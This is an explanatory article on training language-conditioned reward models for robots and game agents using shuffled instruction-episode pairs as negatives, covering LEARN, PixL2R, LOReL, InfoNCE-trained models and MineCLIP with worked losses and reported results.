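# Mismatched instruction–trajectory pairs as negative examples for language-conditioned reward models

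## Learning a reward from instructions and successful demonstrations

A language-conditioned reward model takes a recording of behaviour and a written instruction, and returns a number for how well the behaviour carried out the instruction. Roboticists build these models so that a robot can practise many tasks without a person grading every attempt. Training one requires examples of behaviour that matches its instruction and examples of behaviour that doesn't. Robot datasets contain many matching examples but few mismatched ones, so researchers often create mismatches by pairing a recording of one task with the instruction for another.

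### What the reward does

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next, by trial and error. The policy acts, a reward function turns each step (or each whole attempt) into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the numbers grow. In the standard formulation, as Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) give it in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, the aim is a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected discounted return

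$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward is the only place in this formula where anyone's wishes enter. A reward that pays for brushing against a drawer will produce a robot that brushes against drawers.

Writing the reward by hand is slow. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists some of the hardware that laboratories had used to detect whether a task was done: thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to read the state of a door. Each setup serves one task. Free-form instructions make the problem much worse, because the programmer needs an interpreter that can check any allowed instruction against any state of the world.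 *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The code has to accept every arrangement that satisfies this instruction, wherever the L sits, whichever way it faces and wherever the blue blocks are.

The alternative is to learn the reward from examples. An episode, or trajectory, is one recorded run of behaviour, stored as video frames or states, sometimes with the robot's actions. A matched pair is an episode together with the instruction that someone recorded or wrote for it. Large collections of matched pairs already exist because people need them to train robots by imitation.

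One could also train a policy directly on the same pairs, without learning a reward. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) argue against this in *From Language to Goals*, using the command "go to the fruit bowl" as an example. A reward for this command needs to do little more than detect a fruit bowl, which works in any house. A policy also has to find a route to the bowl, and because the route differs between houses, it must get both the language and the navigation right in a building it was never trained in. They concede that this argument does not hold when further trial and error in the new building would be unsafe or there is no time for it.

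### From score to behaviour

The trained model gives each pairing of an episode and an instruction a score, which can be used to guide behaviour in several ways. Singh and colleagues train a classifier to output a probability of success and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. This reward often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, which gives the policy some guidance before it has ever succeeded. Bahdanau and colleagues give a reward of 1 when the probability is above one half and 0 otherwise. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) recomputes the score after every frame and adds a bonus on success, which a human supervisor judges in the paper's experiments.

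The score can also steer a robot without further policy training. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021), a planner samples many action sequences, and a learned video model predicts the image each would lead to. The reward model scores each predicted image against the instruction. The planner refines the high-scoring sequences over several rounds, and the robot carries out the best one.

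All of these procedures search for behaviour that scores highly, so if the model gives a high score to behaviour that doesn't accomplish the task, they will tend to find it.

### Why successes alone do not suffice

Suppose the model is a classifier $R(\tau, l)$ that takes an episode $\tau$ and an instruction $l$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The usual training loss on a matched pair is $-\log R(\tau, l)$, which is zero when the output is 1. If the training set contains only matched pairs, the model can fit it perfectly by outputting 1 for every input, even a video of an idle arm.

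Negative examples, pairs with the label 0, remove that solution. Their loss is $-\log(1 - R(\tau, l))$, which grows without limit as the output approaches 1. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, a model that ignores its input and always outputs $p$ has an average loss of $-\tfrac12\log p - \tfrac12\log(1-p)$. This is lowest at $p = \tfrac12$, where it equals $\log 2$, or about 0.69. To do better, the model has to use the episode and the instruction. Which of their features it uses depends on what happens to separate the negatives from the positives, and this causes most of the problems with mismatched pairs.

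Failed attempts are the obvious negative examples, and Singh and colleagues note that earlier work on classifier rewards generally needed them alongside successes. Large robot datasets contain few failures because, as Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoboReward*, experts or human operators collect demonstrations for a policy to copy, so failures are unwanted. This makes the data poorly suited to training a model that has to distinguish failure and partial progress from success.

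In DROID, a collection of robot-arm episodes from 13 institutions, the person operating the arm marked each episode as a success or not (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, *DROID*, 2024). About 76,000 were successes and roughly 16,000, or about one in six, were not. The release includes the unsuccessful episodes but doesn't count them towards the dataset's stated size. Failed and near-failed episodes are often discarded or given only a coarse label, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation data. Newer collections have better failure data. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites RoboMIND, which has about 5,000 real failures with their causes annotated, but still describes the large teleoperated datasets as mostly successful demonstrations.

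Annotation can also hide failures, and this is easier to miss. Nair and colleagues started with 3,000 episodes from a policy that was still learning, many of which completed no particular task. They asked crowd workers to describe what the robot was doing as a command, and got answers such as "Rub drawer handle" and "touch the tabletop". A failed attempt to open a drawer can therefore enter the data as a successful example of rubbing its handle. When the instruction is written after the behaviour, nearly every episode matches its instruction, even if the robot was clumsy. Episodes that accomplished nothing drop out, and Nair and colleagues removed those where annotators wrote that the robot did nothing.

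### Making a shuffled negative

An example is a robot arm above a desk with one drawer and a stapler, a simplified version of the desk that Nair and colleagues used. The dataset has four instructions: "open the drawer", "close the drawer", "touch the drawer handle" and "move the stapler". Each instruction accounts for a quarter of the episodes, and every episode is a success.

A shuffled negative is an episode paired with an instruction drawn at random from another episode and labeled "not matching". For example, suppose one episode shows a gripper pulling a drawer open, with the instruction "open the drawer". To make a negative, a program picks another episode at random, such as one where the arm pushes a stapler across the desk. It then pairs the drawer video with the second episode's instruction, "move the stapler", and labels the new pair 0.

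The main attraction of this method is that nobody has to run the robot or watch a video to make the negatives. With 1,000 episodes on the example desk, the program can make 3,000 different negatives by pairing each video with three wrong instructions. The real annotations of Nair and colleagues contained 1,699 distinct instructions for up to 3,000 episodes, which allows around five million negatives. The swap also works in reverse, as when Zhang and colleagues keep the instruction, substitute an unrelated video and train the model to output zero. The method is still used on large datasets. *I-FailSense* (2025), a paper on detecting robot failures, gave each DROID episode it used a randomly mismatched instruction.

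Nair and colleagues require the randomly drawn instruction to differ from the episode's own. Without this check, a quarter of the shuffled negatives on the example desk would be mislabeled, because a random draw returns the same instruction one time in four. The check still lets through false negatives, which are pairs labeled "mismatched" although the instruction is true of the episode. For example, if the program draws "touch the drawer handle" for the video of the drawer opening, it labels the pair 0 even though the gripper did touch the handle. Openings make up a quarter of the desk data and are paired with "touch the drawer handle" a third of the time, so if the arm always opens the drawer by its handle, one shuffled negative in twelve is mislabeled from this source alone. Nair and colleagues knew that differently worded instructions can describe the same task, and accepted the noise.

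### The cell that stays empty

In an instruction–trajectory pair, the instruction may belong to another task, or the robot may have failed to finish the task that the instruction names. Each problem can be present or absent, which gives the four cases in the table below. In all four, the robot is trying to open the drawer.

| | Robot finishes opening the drawer | Robot does not finish |
|---|---|---|
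| **Right instruction:** "open the drawer" | The drawer ends up open. Matched pair, label 1. | The gripper slips off the handle and the drawer stays shut. No training pairs. |
| **Wrong instruction:** "move the stapler" | The drawer ends up open, the stapler hasn't moved. Shuffled negative, label 0. | The gripper slips off the handle, the stapler hasn't moved. Shuffled negative, label 0, where the training includes partial recordings. |

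Matched pairs show a finished task with the right instruction. Shuffling the instructions among whole successful episodes adds finished tasks with the wrong instruction. A model that trains on every opening stretch of a mismatched video, as Zhang and colleagues' model does, also gets unfinished tasks with the wrong instruction. Shuffling never pairs a failed attempt with its own instruction. Models that predict progress get some unfinished examples with the right instruction, because their training labels between 0 and 1 cover the early frames of matched episodes. But those frames come from attempts that went on to succeed, and a gripper approaching a good grasp looks different from one that has just lost its grasp.

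A learning policy spends most of its time failing at the instruction it was given. When it is told to open the drawer, the drawer mostly stays shut for a long while, and the reward model has to score those failures against "open the drawer". Sometimes the arm bumps into the stapler instead, which does resemble a shuffled negative, where a trajectory is paired with the wrong instruction. But a policy that began by imitating demonstrations will tend to fail in ways that look like attempts at the task. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason not to train the reward model on successes and mismatches alone. The model will probably encounter failures that its training never included, and it may reward them highly if it has overfitted to the successful demonstrations.

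That outcome is a false-positive reward, a high score for behaviour that did not carry out the instruction. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, describe a case that belongs in the empty cell. The instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, and the agent collects its reward for picking up the tool. (They also write of false negatives, meaning correct behaviour that earns no reward. That is an error in the model's output, whereas a false negative among shuffled pairs is an error in a training label.)

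The table's columns and rows correspond to two abilities. Instruction discrimination is the ability to tell which of several instructions an episode belongs to. It is measured by comparing scores down a column, where the episode is fixed. For example, the video of the opening drawer should score higher with "open the drawer" than with "move the stapler". Completion recognition is the ability to tell whether an episode finished the task in a given instruction. It is measured by comparing scores along a row, where the instruction is fixed. With "open the drawer", the video of the opening drawer should score higher than the video of the slipped gripper. Completion recognition matters most for training a policy, because the instruction stays the same from one attempt to the next.

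Training on shuffled negatives clearly requires a reward model to distinguish between instructions, but it is much less clear that it requires anything more. Suppose an attempt detector outputs 1 whenever the arm is working on the right object in roughly the right manner, and an outcome detector outputs 1 only if the drawer is actually open. On a video of the drawer being fully opened, both output 1 for "open the drawer" and 0 for "move the stapler", so the training loss on these pairs doesn't favor either detector. But they give opposite answers for "open the drawer" when the gripper slips without opening it.

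Some shuffled negatives do resemble failed attempts, which is why the example desk includes "touch the drawer handle". When the program pairs an episode of handle-touching with "open the drawer", the result shows a gripper on the handle and a drawer that stays shut, with the label 0. This looks a lot like a failed opening, and an attempt detector would get it wrong. By the same arithmetic as before, one shuffled negative in twelve is of this useful kind, so the two tasks that produce the false negatives also produce the best negatives in the set. The stapler task gets no negatives like this, because none of the other three instructions, properly carried out, looks like an arm that reached for the stapler and missed.

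Liang and colleagues state the general rule that a model judging success can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover. Mismatched pairs may therefore teach a model to recognise a finished task, or only to tell instructions apart. The result depends on how often a random swap produces a pair that looks like a failed attempt, and on which cues the model has learned to use when it doesn't.

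## Classifiers trained on shuffled instruction–episode pairs

The most direct use of shuffled negatives is to train a classifier to tell them from matched pairs. On the example desk, the training goes like this:

1. Draw a matched pair, such as the drawer video with "open the drawer", and give it the label 1.
2. Make a shuffled negative, such as the drawer video with "move the stapler", and give it the label 0.
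3. Repeat until the batch holds equal numbers of both.
4. Compute the loss on the batch, adjust the model's weights to lower it, and start again with a new batch.
5. When training ends, freeze the model and use its output as the reward, or turn the output into one.

The loss in step 4 is binary cross-entropy, which adds up the two penalties from the previous section:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log R_\theta(\tau,l)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(\tau',l')\sim\mathcal{N}}\big[\log\big(1-R_\theta(\tau',l')\big)\big].$$

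Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of matched pairs, $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of mismatched pairs, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. Suppose the model scores the drawer video 0.9 when paired with "open the drawer" and 0.2 when paired with "move the stapler". The two penalties are about 0.11 and 0.22, for a total of 0.33. A model that outputs 0.5 for both pairs has a total penalty of 1.39.

Step 3 matters because wrong instructions vastly outnumber right ones. If a batch held nine negatives for each positive, a model that ignored its input would do best by always outputting 0.1. Scores would then sit low in general, and a rule that pays out above one half would rarely pay. With equal numbers, one half is the output for a pair that could as easily be either. (What the best possible classifier outputs for other pairs has an exact answer, which comes later.)

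### Matching descriptions to action counts

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) introduced one early system of this kind, the LanguagE-Action Reward Network (LEARN), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. LEARN used no images. They built it for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs ladders and dodges skulls, and cut recordings of 20 human games into 2,708 three-second clips. Crowd workers wrote instructions for the clips, and 6,870 instructions remained after a check for useless answers.

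LEARN reduces a clip to an action-frequency vector. A program picks two time steps and computes the fraction of steps between them that the player spent on each of the game's 18 actions. A clip of someone walking left and jumping once might give 0.8 for "left", 0.1 for "jump-left" and 0.1 for no action. The network takes this vector and a description, and outputs probabilities for two classes, RELATED and UNRELATED.

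The negatives are made in two ways. The first is the usual shuffle, which keeps the vector and pairs it with a different description drawn uniformly at random from the data. The second keeps the true description and pairs it with a random vector. The network may have been able to reject these random vectors very easily, without using the description. Ten of the 18 actions together make up less than 1% of the training data, so a vector that spreads its weight over all 18 looks unlike anything a human player did.

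During policy training, LEARN scores the agent's actions so far against the instruction. The score is $\phi(f_t) = p_R(f_t) - p_U(f_t)$, the probability of RELATED minus that of UNRELATED, where $f_t$ is the vector at step $t$. The agent receives

$$R_{\text{lang}}(f_t) = \gamma\,\phi(f_t) - \phi(f_{t-1}),$$

which roughly pays it for raising the score and charges it for lowering the score. Rewards of this form, called potential-based shaping rewards, don't change which policy is best, so a bad classifier can slow learning down but can't redefine the task. The game itself still paid 1 for reaching the goal.

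With LEARN's rewards, agents completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, against 903 without them. Learning was significantly faster on 11 of 15 tasks and slower on one. For "climb down the ladder", the reward correlated positively with only one of the eight common actions, "down". The slower task had descriptions with the word "jump", which LEARN handled poorly. Goyal and colleagues suspect this was because people use the same word whether the player jumps left, right or straight up.

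LEARN could not have learned to recognize completion from any set of negatives, because its input doesn't contain the outcome. A player who climbs down a ladder and a player who presses "down" while standing on the floor produce the same vector. The method worked anyway, probably because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction, as Goyal and colleagues point out, and because the game supplied the real success signal. The reward also didn't need to be very accurate. On the one task where they tested this, it still helped after they added a good deal of random noise to the score.

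The gains did not carry over to a changing environment. In *ELLA*, Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) reimplemented LEARN as a baseline in BabyAI, a grid world where objects are placed differently for every task, and it did poorly. They suggest that LEARN works in Montezuma's Revenge because each task starts from a fixed position in a fixed room, so a given instruction always calls for much the same mix of actions. In BabyAI, "go to a purple ball" may need left turns in one episode and right turns in the next, so action counts reveal little about the instruction.

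They didn't test this explanation, and they name another difference that could account for the result. Their LEARN classifier was trained on simple instructions like "go to a purple ball" but had to score compound ones like "put the purple ball next to the blue key". LEARN's original clips aren't easy to learn from either. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (2023), one version of a classifier trained on 5,000 of them reached a balanced accuracy of 55%, where guessing gives 50%.

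For their own method, Mirchandani and colleagues trained a classifier on the agent's final view of each episode. They paired each final view with its own instruction as a positive example and with 35 mismatched instructions as negatives, and they added a random view from the same episode as another negative. The classifier reached 99% accuracy on a balanced validation set.

### From actions to pixels

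In *PixL2R*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) replaced the action counts with video from three cameras. They simulated a robot arm at a table with everyday objects such as buttons, windows and faucets. They defined 13 tasks, built 100 scenes for each, and recorded one video per scene of the arm completing the task. Crowd workers wrote 520 descriptions. Almost none mentioned any object except the one the arm was handling, so a description could be paired with any of the 100 scenes for its task.

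A classifier given video, unlike one given action counts, can reject some mismatched pairs without checking what the arm did. If the arm presses a button on a table with no window, and the shuffled description is "open the window", the classifier can reject the pair because no window is in view. To prevent this, Goyal and colleagues took the wrong description from a task involving another object in the same scene. They drew from all 12 other tasks only when the scene held a single object.

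They then measured how strongly the prediction responded to each word, scaled so that the most influential word in a description scores 1. In "push the green button", "green" scored 1.00, "button" 0.94 and "push" only 0.53. In "turn on the faucet", "on" scored 1.00, "turn" 0.94 and "faucet" 0.87. They explain that a button in this world can only be pushed, so the verb adds nothing, whereas a faucet turns both ways. The model relied on verbs roughly to the extent that they distinguished the tasks. Very few negatives can have contributed to this, because an opening window could be paired with "close the window" only in a single-object scene, and then in about one draw in twelve.

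None of this required the model to check that the button had gone down. A reward model has to score attempts that are still under way, so Goyal and colleagues trained on randomly shortened videos and kept the label RELATED when a shortened video was paired with its own description. The classifier therefore learned to accept even videos in which the arm was still on its way to the button.

They noticed that the shortened videos were hard to classify and tried a different target. For the first $k$ frames of a video with $L$ frames, the model had to predict $s\,k/L$, with $s=1$ for a matched description and $s=-1$ for a mismatched one. The target starts near 0 and moves towards 1 or −1 as the video plays, so the model only has to predict a small difference between matched and mismatched descriptions from the early frames.

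| Reward used in training | Successful episodes (mean) | p-value against hand-written reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward alone | 79.4 | – |
| Plus classifier | 102.0 | 0.64 |
| Plus graded target | 126.9 | 0.03 |

These averages cover 16 scenes that Goyal and colleagues selected because the hand-written reward clearly outperformed a bare success signal in them. They compared the classifier and the version with the graded target to the hand-written reward, but not to each other, so the advantage of grading is plausible but not established.

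### Classifying a change between two images

Nair and colleagues used the shuffled-pair classifier on a physical robot. Their method, LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning), trains a classifier $R_\theta(s_0, s, l)$ that takes the first image of an episode, the current image and the instruction, and outputs the probability that the change between the two images carries out the instruction. A frozen pretrained language model first encodes the instruction as a vector.

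LOReL ignores the actions because many of the recorded movements were poor. It assumes only that the change between the start and the end of an episode fits what the annotator wrote. It uses the first image because many instructions are relative to it. For example, "move right" means right of wherever the arm began. Because LOReL compares only the start and the end, it can't evaluate instructions about how the robot moves, such as "move in a circle slowly".

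After filtering, 1,600 robot episodes remained, and one positive from each is not much. Nair and colleagues therefore counted any image from the first quarter of an episode, paired with any image from the last quarter, as a positive. In an episode of 50 steps this gives well over a hundred positives. Some are wrong. If the drawer comes open only in the final moments, the set includes images of a shut drawer with "open the drawer" and the label 1. They accepted this risk, and it paid off: with only the exact first and last images as positives, average success on the robot fell from 66% to 32%. (The stapler task went the other way, from 50% to 70%.)

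When Nair and colleagues make shuffled negatives, they only check that the text of the two instructions differs, so an instruction can be labeled a mismatch for an episode it correctly describes. In their list of the most common annotations, "open the drawer" appears 55 times. "Open the left drawer", "open left drawer", "open the right drawer", "open right drawer" and "open drawer" together appear 367 times, and "open the drawer" is true of every one of those episodes. With two annotations per episode, the filtered data contains at most 3,200 annotations, so at least one in nine shuffled negatives for "open the drawer" is a false negative.

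Nair and colleagues justify using noisy negatives by noting that earlier work had trained useful reward classifiers with them, and that their own classifier was useful too. For "open the drawer", the noise should do little harm if about one in nine of the shuffled negatives shows a drawer opening. With one shuffled negative per positive, about 90% of the drawer openings paired with that instruction still have the label 1. The mislabeled pairs pull the score for a drawer opening somewhat below 1, but it stays well above the score for a moved stapler, and their planner only uses the order of the scores.

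LOReL's other negative keeps the instruction and swaps the first and last images. For "open the drawer", the swapped pair starts with the drawer open, ends with it shut, and is labeled 0. The objects, lighting and instruction are the same as in the positive, so the classifier can separate the two only by the direction of the change. Nair and colleagues added these pairs so that the reward would track progress over time instead of incidental visual features. Later methods similarly rewind whole videos.

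### What the swapped images added

Nair and colleagues tested whether the swapped pairs mattered by training LOReL on the robot data with and without them, then running 10 trials per task with each version.

| Instruction | What counted as success | With swapped negatives | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open the left drawer" | Drawer opens at least 1 inch further | 90% | 30% |
| "Open the right drawer" | Drawer opens at least 1 inch further | 40% | 0% |
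| "Move the stapler" | Stapler moves by any amount | 50% | 0% |
| "Reach the marker" | Gripper comes within 1 inch of a marker | 70% | 70% |
| "Reach the cabinet" | Gripper touches the cabinet | 80% | 80% |
| **Average** | | **66%** | **36%** |

The version with only shuffled negatives, and no swapped ones, reached for objects as well as the full version did, but it mostly failed to move them.

This is roughly what one would expect if shuffled negatives had taught the classifier to tell instructions apart and little else. For reaching tasks, telling instructions apart is nearly the same problem as recognising success, because the position of the gripper both distinguishes "reach the cabinet" from "reach the stapler" and determines whether the reach succeeded. But a classifier can tell "open the left drawer" from "reach the stapler" just by detecting that the gripper is at the left drawer,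 whether or not the drawer has moved. The data did contain negatives that would have exposed this shortcut, such as episodes annotated "reach the left drawer", but there were only 34 of those annotations, so a random draw would have found one perhaps once or twice in a hundred tries.

This account explains the stapler result less well. When the first and last images of a stapler episode are swapped, the stapler has still moved, only in the opposite direction, so "move the stapler" is true of the swapped pair and its label of 0 is wrong. Yet removing these mislabeled pairs lowered success from 50% to 0%, and they can hardly have helped by showing the model what an unmoved stapler looks like. Nair and colleagues also say the swapped pairs keep the classifier from overfitting to the objects in the scene, which seems the likelier explanation here. The robot data covered many scenes, and a classifier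 with only shuffled negatives could have learned which scenes tend to go with which instructions.

Each task had only ten trials. For the left drawer, 9 successes against 3 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02 on Fisher's exact test, where the p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The p-value is 0.03 for the stapler and 0.09 for the right drawer. Pooling the three tasks gives 18 successes in 30 trials against 3 in 30, with a p-value of about 0.0001, so chance is very unlikely to explain the overall drop. The matching results on the reaching tasks are much weaker evidence that nothing changed there, because 7 successes in 10 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

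Even with more trials, part of the gap could have come from how one training run happened to turn out, because Nair and colleagues trained three models of each kind in simulation but mention no repeated training for the robot. More trials also would not have separated the reward model's effect from that of the video predictor and planner it was tested with. A success shows that the planner found a good action sequence, but not that the classifier would rank a slipped grasp below an open drawer.

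In simulation, the result was nearly the reverse. Removing the swapped negatives lowered average success from 56% to 55%, while removing the shuffled ones lowered it to 27%. Without shuffled negatives, the classifier fit its training data more easily but worked less well as a reward. Nair and colleagues attribute the difference between the two settings to the simulated data, which had an unchanging scene and 50,000 episodes instead of 1,600.

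Shuffling alone may also have been enough in simulation because many of the random pairs already resembled failed attempts. A program annotated the simulated episodes by checking which objects had moved, and it wrote "Do nothing" when none had. Around 20% of the episodes completed no task, and these stayed in the training set. Pairing one of them with "open drawer" gives an example labeled 0 in which the arm moves but the drawer doesn't, as in a failed attempt. The simulated tasks also included opposites, such as opening and closing the drawer.

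Restoring the filtered-out "do nothing" episodes reduced average success on the robot to 26%. But those episodes made up almost half of the robot data, and annotators often wrote "do nothing" when they couldn't tell what the robot was doing. It remains unclear whether a smaller, cleaner set of failures could have replaced the swapped pairs.

### Later classifiers

LOReL became a standard baseline. *LIV* (2023) tested reward models by planning with them, and LOReL performed adequately after an upgrade to its image encoder but trailed the paper's own method. In *Video-Language Critic* (2024), LOReL was one of the two strongest of five older reward models, though policies learned faster on average from the scores of the paper's own model. Visual inspection of the reward curves in that paper also found that its model separated successes from failures better than LOReL did.

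The mix of negatives has also changed. *GHIL-Glue* (2024) trains a classifier on a current image, a goal image and an instruction. Of its negatives, 40% have the wrong instruction, 40% have swapped images, and 20% have a goal image from another episode. Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept mismatched pairs but replaced the classifier with a model trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and a progress target. *WMPO* (2025) kept the balanced batches and cross-entropy loss but has no mismatched instructions. Its positives are the final clips of successful episodes, and its negatives are earlier clips from those episodes and clips from recorded failures.

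## Vision-language rewards trained with InfoNCE

InfoNCE is a loss that trains a model to pick an item's true partner out of a batch of candidates, so the mismatches come from the rest of the batch. A binary classifier instead scores one pair at a time, and its designers have to decide how many mismatches to draw and from where. InfoNCE is best known from CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model for matching images with captions. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers built several reward models by training CLIP's weights further on video.

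### One batch, worked through

The model has two encoders. One turns a video clip or an image into a vector, and the other turns an instruction into a vector with the same number of entries. The similarity of the two vectors is usually the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a batch holds three matched pairs from the example desk. The model computes the similarity of every video with every instruction, and halfway through training it might produce these nine numbers:

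| | "open the drawer" | "close the drawer" | "move the stapler" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drawer opening** | **0.6** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Drawer closing** | 0.4 | **0.6** | 0.1 |
| **Stapler moving** | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.7** |

The diagonal holds the matched pairs. The other six cells each pair a video with another episode's instruction, so they are shuffled negatives. A batch of $B$ matched pairs gives $B^2-B$ shuffled negatives. *LIV* used batches of 512 clips in its main training run, which gives 261,632 negatives per step.

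The loss treats each row as a multiple-choice question: which instruction belongs to this video? A softmax turns the similarities $S_{ij}$ into probabilities,

$$p(l_j\mid v_i)=\frac{\exp(S_{ij}/T)}{\sum_{k}\exp(S_{ik}/T)},$$

where $T$ is a positive number called the temperature. With $T=0.1$, the exponentials in the top row are $e^6$, $e^5$ and $e^2$, or about 403, 148 and 7. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The penalty for this row is $-\log 0.72$, or about 0.33.

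Each column is a question too: which video belongs to this instruction? For "close the drawer", the probabilities are 0.27 for the opening drawer, 0.73 for the closing one and under 0.01 for the stapler, so the penalty is 0.32. The usual form of the loss averages the row and column penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/T}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}/T}}+\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/T}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ki}/T}}\right].$$

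It comes to 0.16 for this batch. A model that gave all nine cells the same similarity would have a loss of $\log 3$, or 1.10. (The similarities that minimise the loss over a whole dataset have an exact formula, which comes later.)

The temperature $T$ controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities. At $T=1$ the top row's probabilities would be 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, and at $T=0.05$ the right instruction would get 0.88. In each row, training pushes the wrong similarities down in proportion to their probabilities, so in the top row at $T=0.1$ it pushes "close the drawer" down twenty times as hard as "move the stapler". The model therefore learns very little from the stapler instruction once it can tell staplers from drawers, and whether a batch contains a wrong instruction closer to the right one depends on luck and the batch size.

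The column-wise comparison in InfoNCE keeps the instruction fixed and varies the video, which is the comparison needed to recognize whether a task was completed. But the other videos are successful episodes of other tasks, so none of them shows a failure such as a slipped gripper.

InfoNCE also produces false negatives, because the standard loss treats a clip and another clip's instruction as a mismatch even when the two clips have the same instruction. With the desk's four instructions, a random batch of three would contain a repeat five times in eight. Real annotations vary more. LIV's main training data had about 90,000 clips with 20,000 distinct annotations, so even if the repeats were spread evenly, a batch of 512 would contain about five pairs of clips with identical text. Only about ten of the 261,632 negative cells would be mislabeled, but an accurate model gives those cells high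 similarities, so the loss pushes those similarities down strongly.

### Turning a similarity into a reward

The simplest reward is the similarity itself, which would be 0.6 for the opening drawer and "open the drawer". But this number has no fixed meaning. The softmax depends only on differences between similarities, so adding 0.2 to all nine cells would not change the loss.

One remedy is to subtract the video's similarity to a neutral baseline prompt, such as "a robot arm above a desk", from its similarity to the instruction. If the video scores 0.60 with the instruction and 0.45 with the baseline prompt, the reward is 0.15. The subtraction removes some of the credit that any video of the desk would get.

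Another remedy is to run the softmax again with a list of negative prompts, and use the probability of the right one. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, did this with MineCLIP, a reward model for the video game Minecraft. For the instruction "shear a sheep", the negative prompts include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The reward is

$$r=\max\!\Big(P_G-\frac{1}{N_T},\,0\Big),$$

where $P_G$ is the probability of the right instruction and $N_T$ is the number of prompts, so that $1/N_T$ is what guessing would give. With the three desk instructions as prompts, the opening drawer earns $0.72-0.33$, or 0.39.

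When Fan and colleagues used $P_G$ alone, without subtracting the guessing rate, success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to zero and success at milking one fell from 64.5% to 8.6%. They say they set negative rewards to zero because probabilities below the guessing rate are very uncertain.

The prompts also determine which failures the reward can reject. Suppose the gripper slips off the drawer handle, and the model gives this video similarities of 0.55, 0.5 and 0.2 with the three desk instructions. The probability of "open the drawer" is then 0.61, and the failed attempt receives a reward of 0.28. If the list also contains "touch the drawer handle", with a similarity of 0.65, the probability drops to 0.23, which is below the guessing rate of 0.25, so the reward is zero. Adding a prompt that describes the failure can therefore make up for a missing negative in training, provided the model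 has learned to tell touching a handle from opening a drawer.

A reward can also be the change in the score, as in LEARN. Fan and colleagues found that their formula worked well for animals and monsters, which keep moving, but poorly for objects that stand still. An agent told to find a nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game, could learn to stare at the portal without going any closer. For such tasks they set the reward to $P_{G,t}-P_{G,t-1}$, the rise in probability since the previous step. *LIV* likewise uses the change in similarity. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the last score minus the first, so an agent can't get more reward by lingering.

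### MineCLIP in Minecraft

Fan and colleagues built MineCLIP's training data from more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos on YouTube. They searched the transcripts for the names of things in the game and got 640,000 pairs, each with a clip of up to 16 seconds and the words spoken around that time. The model takes 16 frames from each clip as input. When it scores an agent, it takes the agent's latest 16 frames.

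They then trained agents on eight tasks for which the game can check success. MineCLIP's reward was added to a bonus for real success. The table compares this combination with a hand-written reward plus the same bonus, and with the bonus alone.

| Task | MineCLIP plus bonus | Hand-written reward | Bonus alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
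| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

MineCLIP clearly helped, with average success of 37%, against 7% with the bonus alone. The hand-written reward averaged 45%, and a paired test found no significant difference between it and MineCLIP (p = 0.40). With eight tasks and such scattered results, the test could easily have missed a real gap, so Fan and colleagues are too generous in calling the two comparable. These tasks also provide little evidence of whether MineCLIP recognises a finished task, since the game detected completion.

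Four other tasks (finding a portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpet) had no such check, so MineCLIP supplied the whole reward. Success rates ranged from 33% to 98%, but MineCLIP was also used to determine which episodes succeeded. Fan and colleagues tested its classifications on 100 successful and 100 failed human-labeled episodes per task. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real successes it found with the share of its claimed successes that were real, was at least 97 out of 100 on every task.

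This is good evidence that MineCLIP can recognise success on these four tasks, but success on them is unusually easy to recognise. For example, an agent that has found an ocean or laid carpet has the ocean or carpet in view. On five more complex activities, the F1 score ranged from 96 for riding a minecart to 64 for building a house. The labeled episodes also don't show how accurately MineCLIP scores an agent that has been trained to raise MineCLIP's scores.

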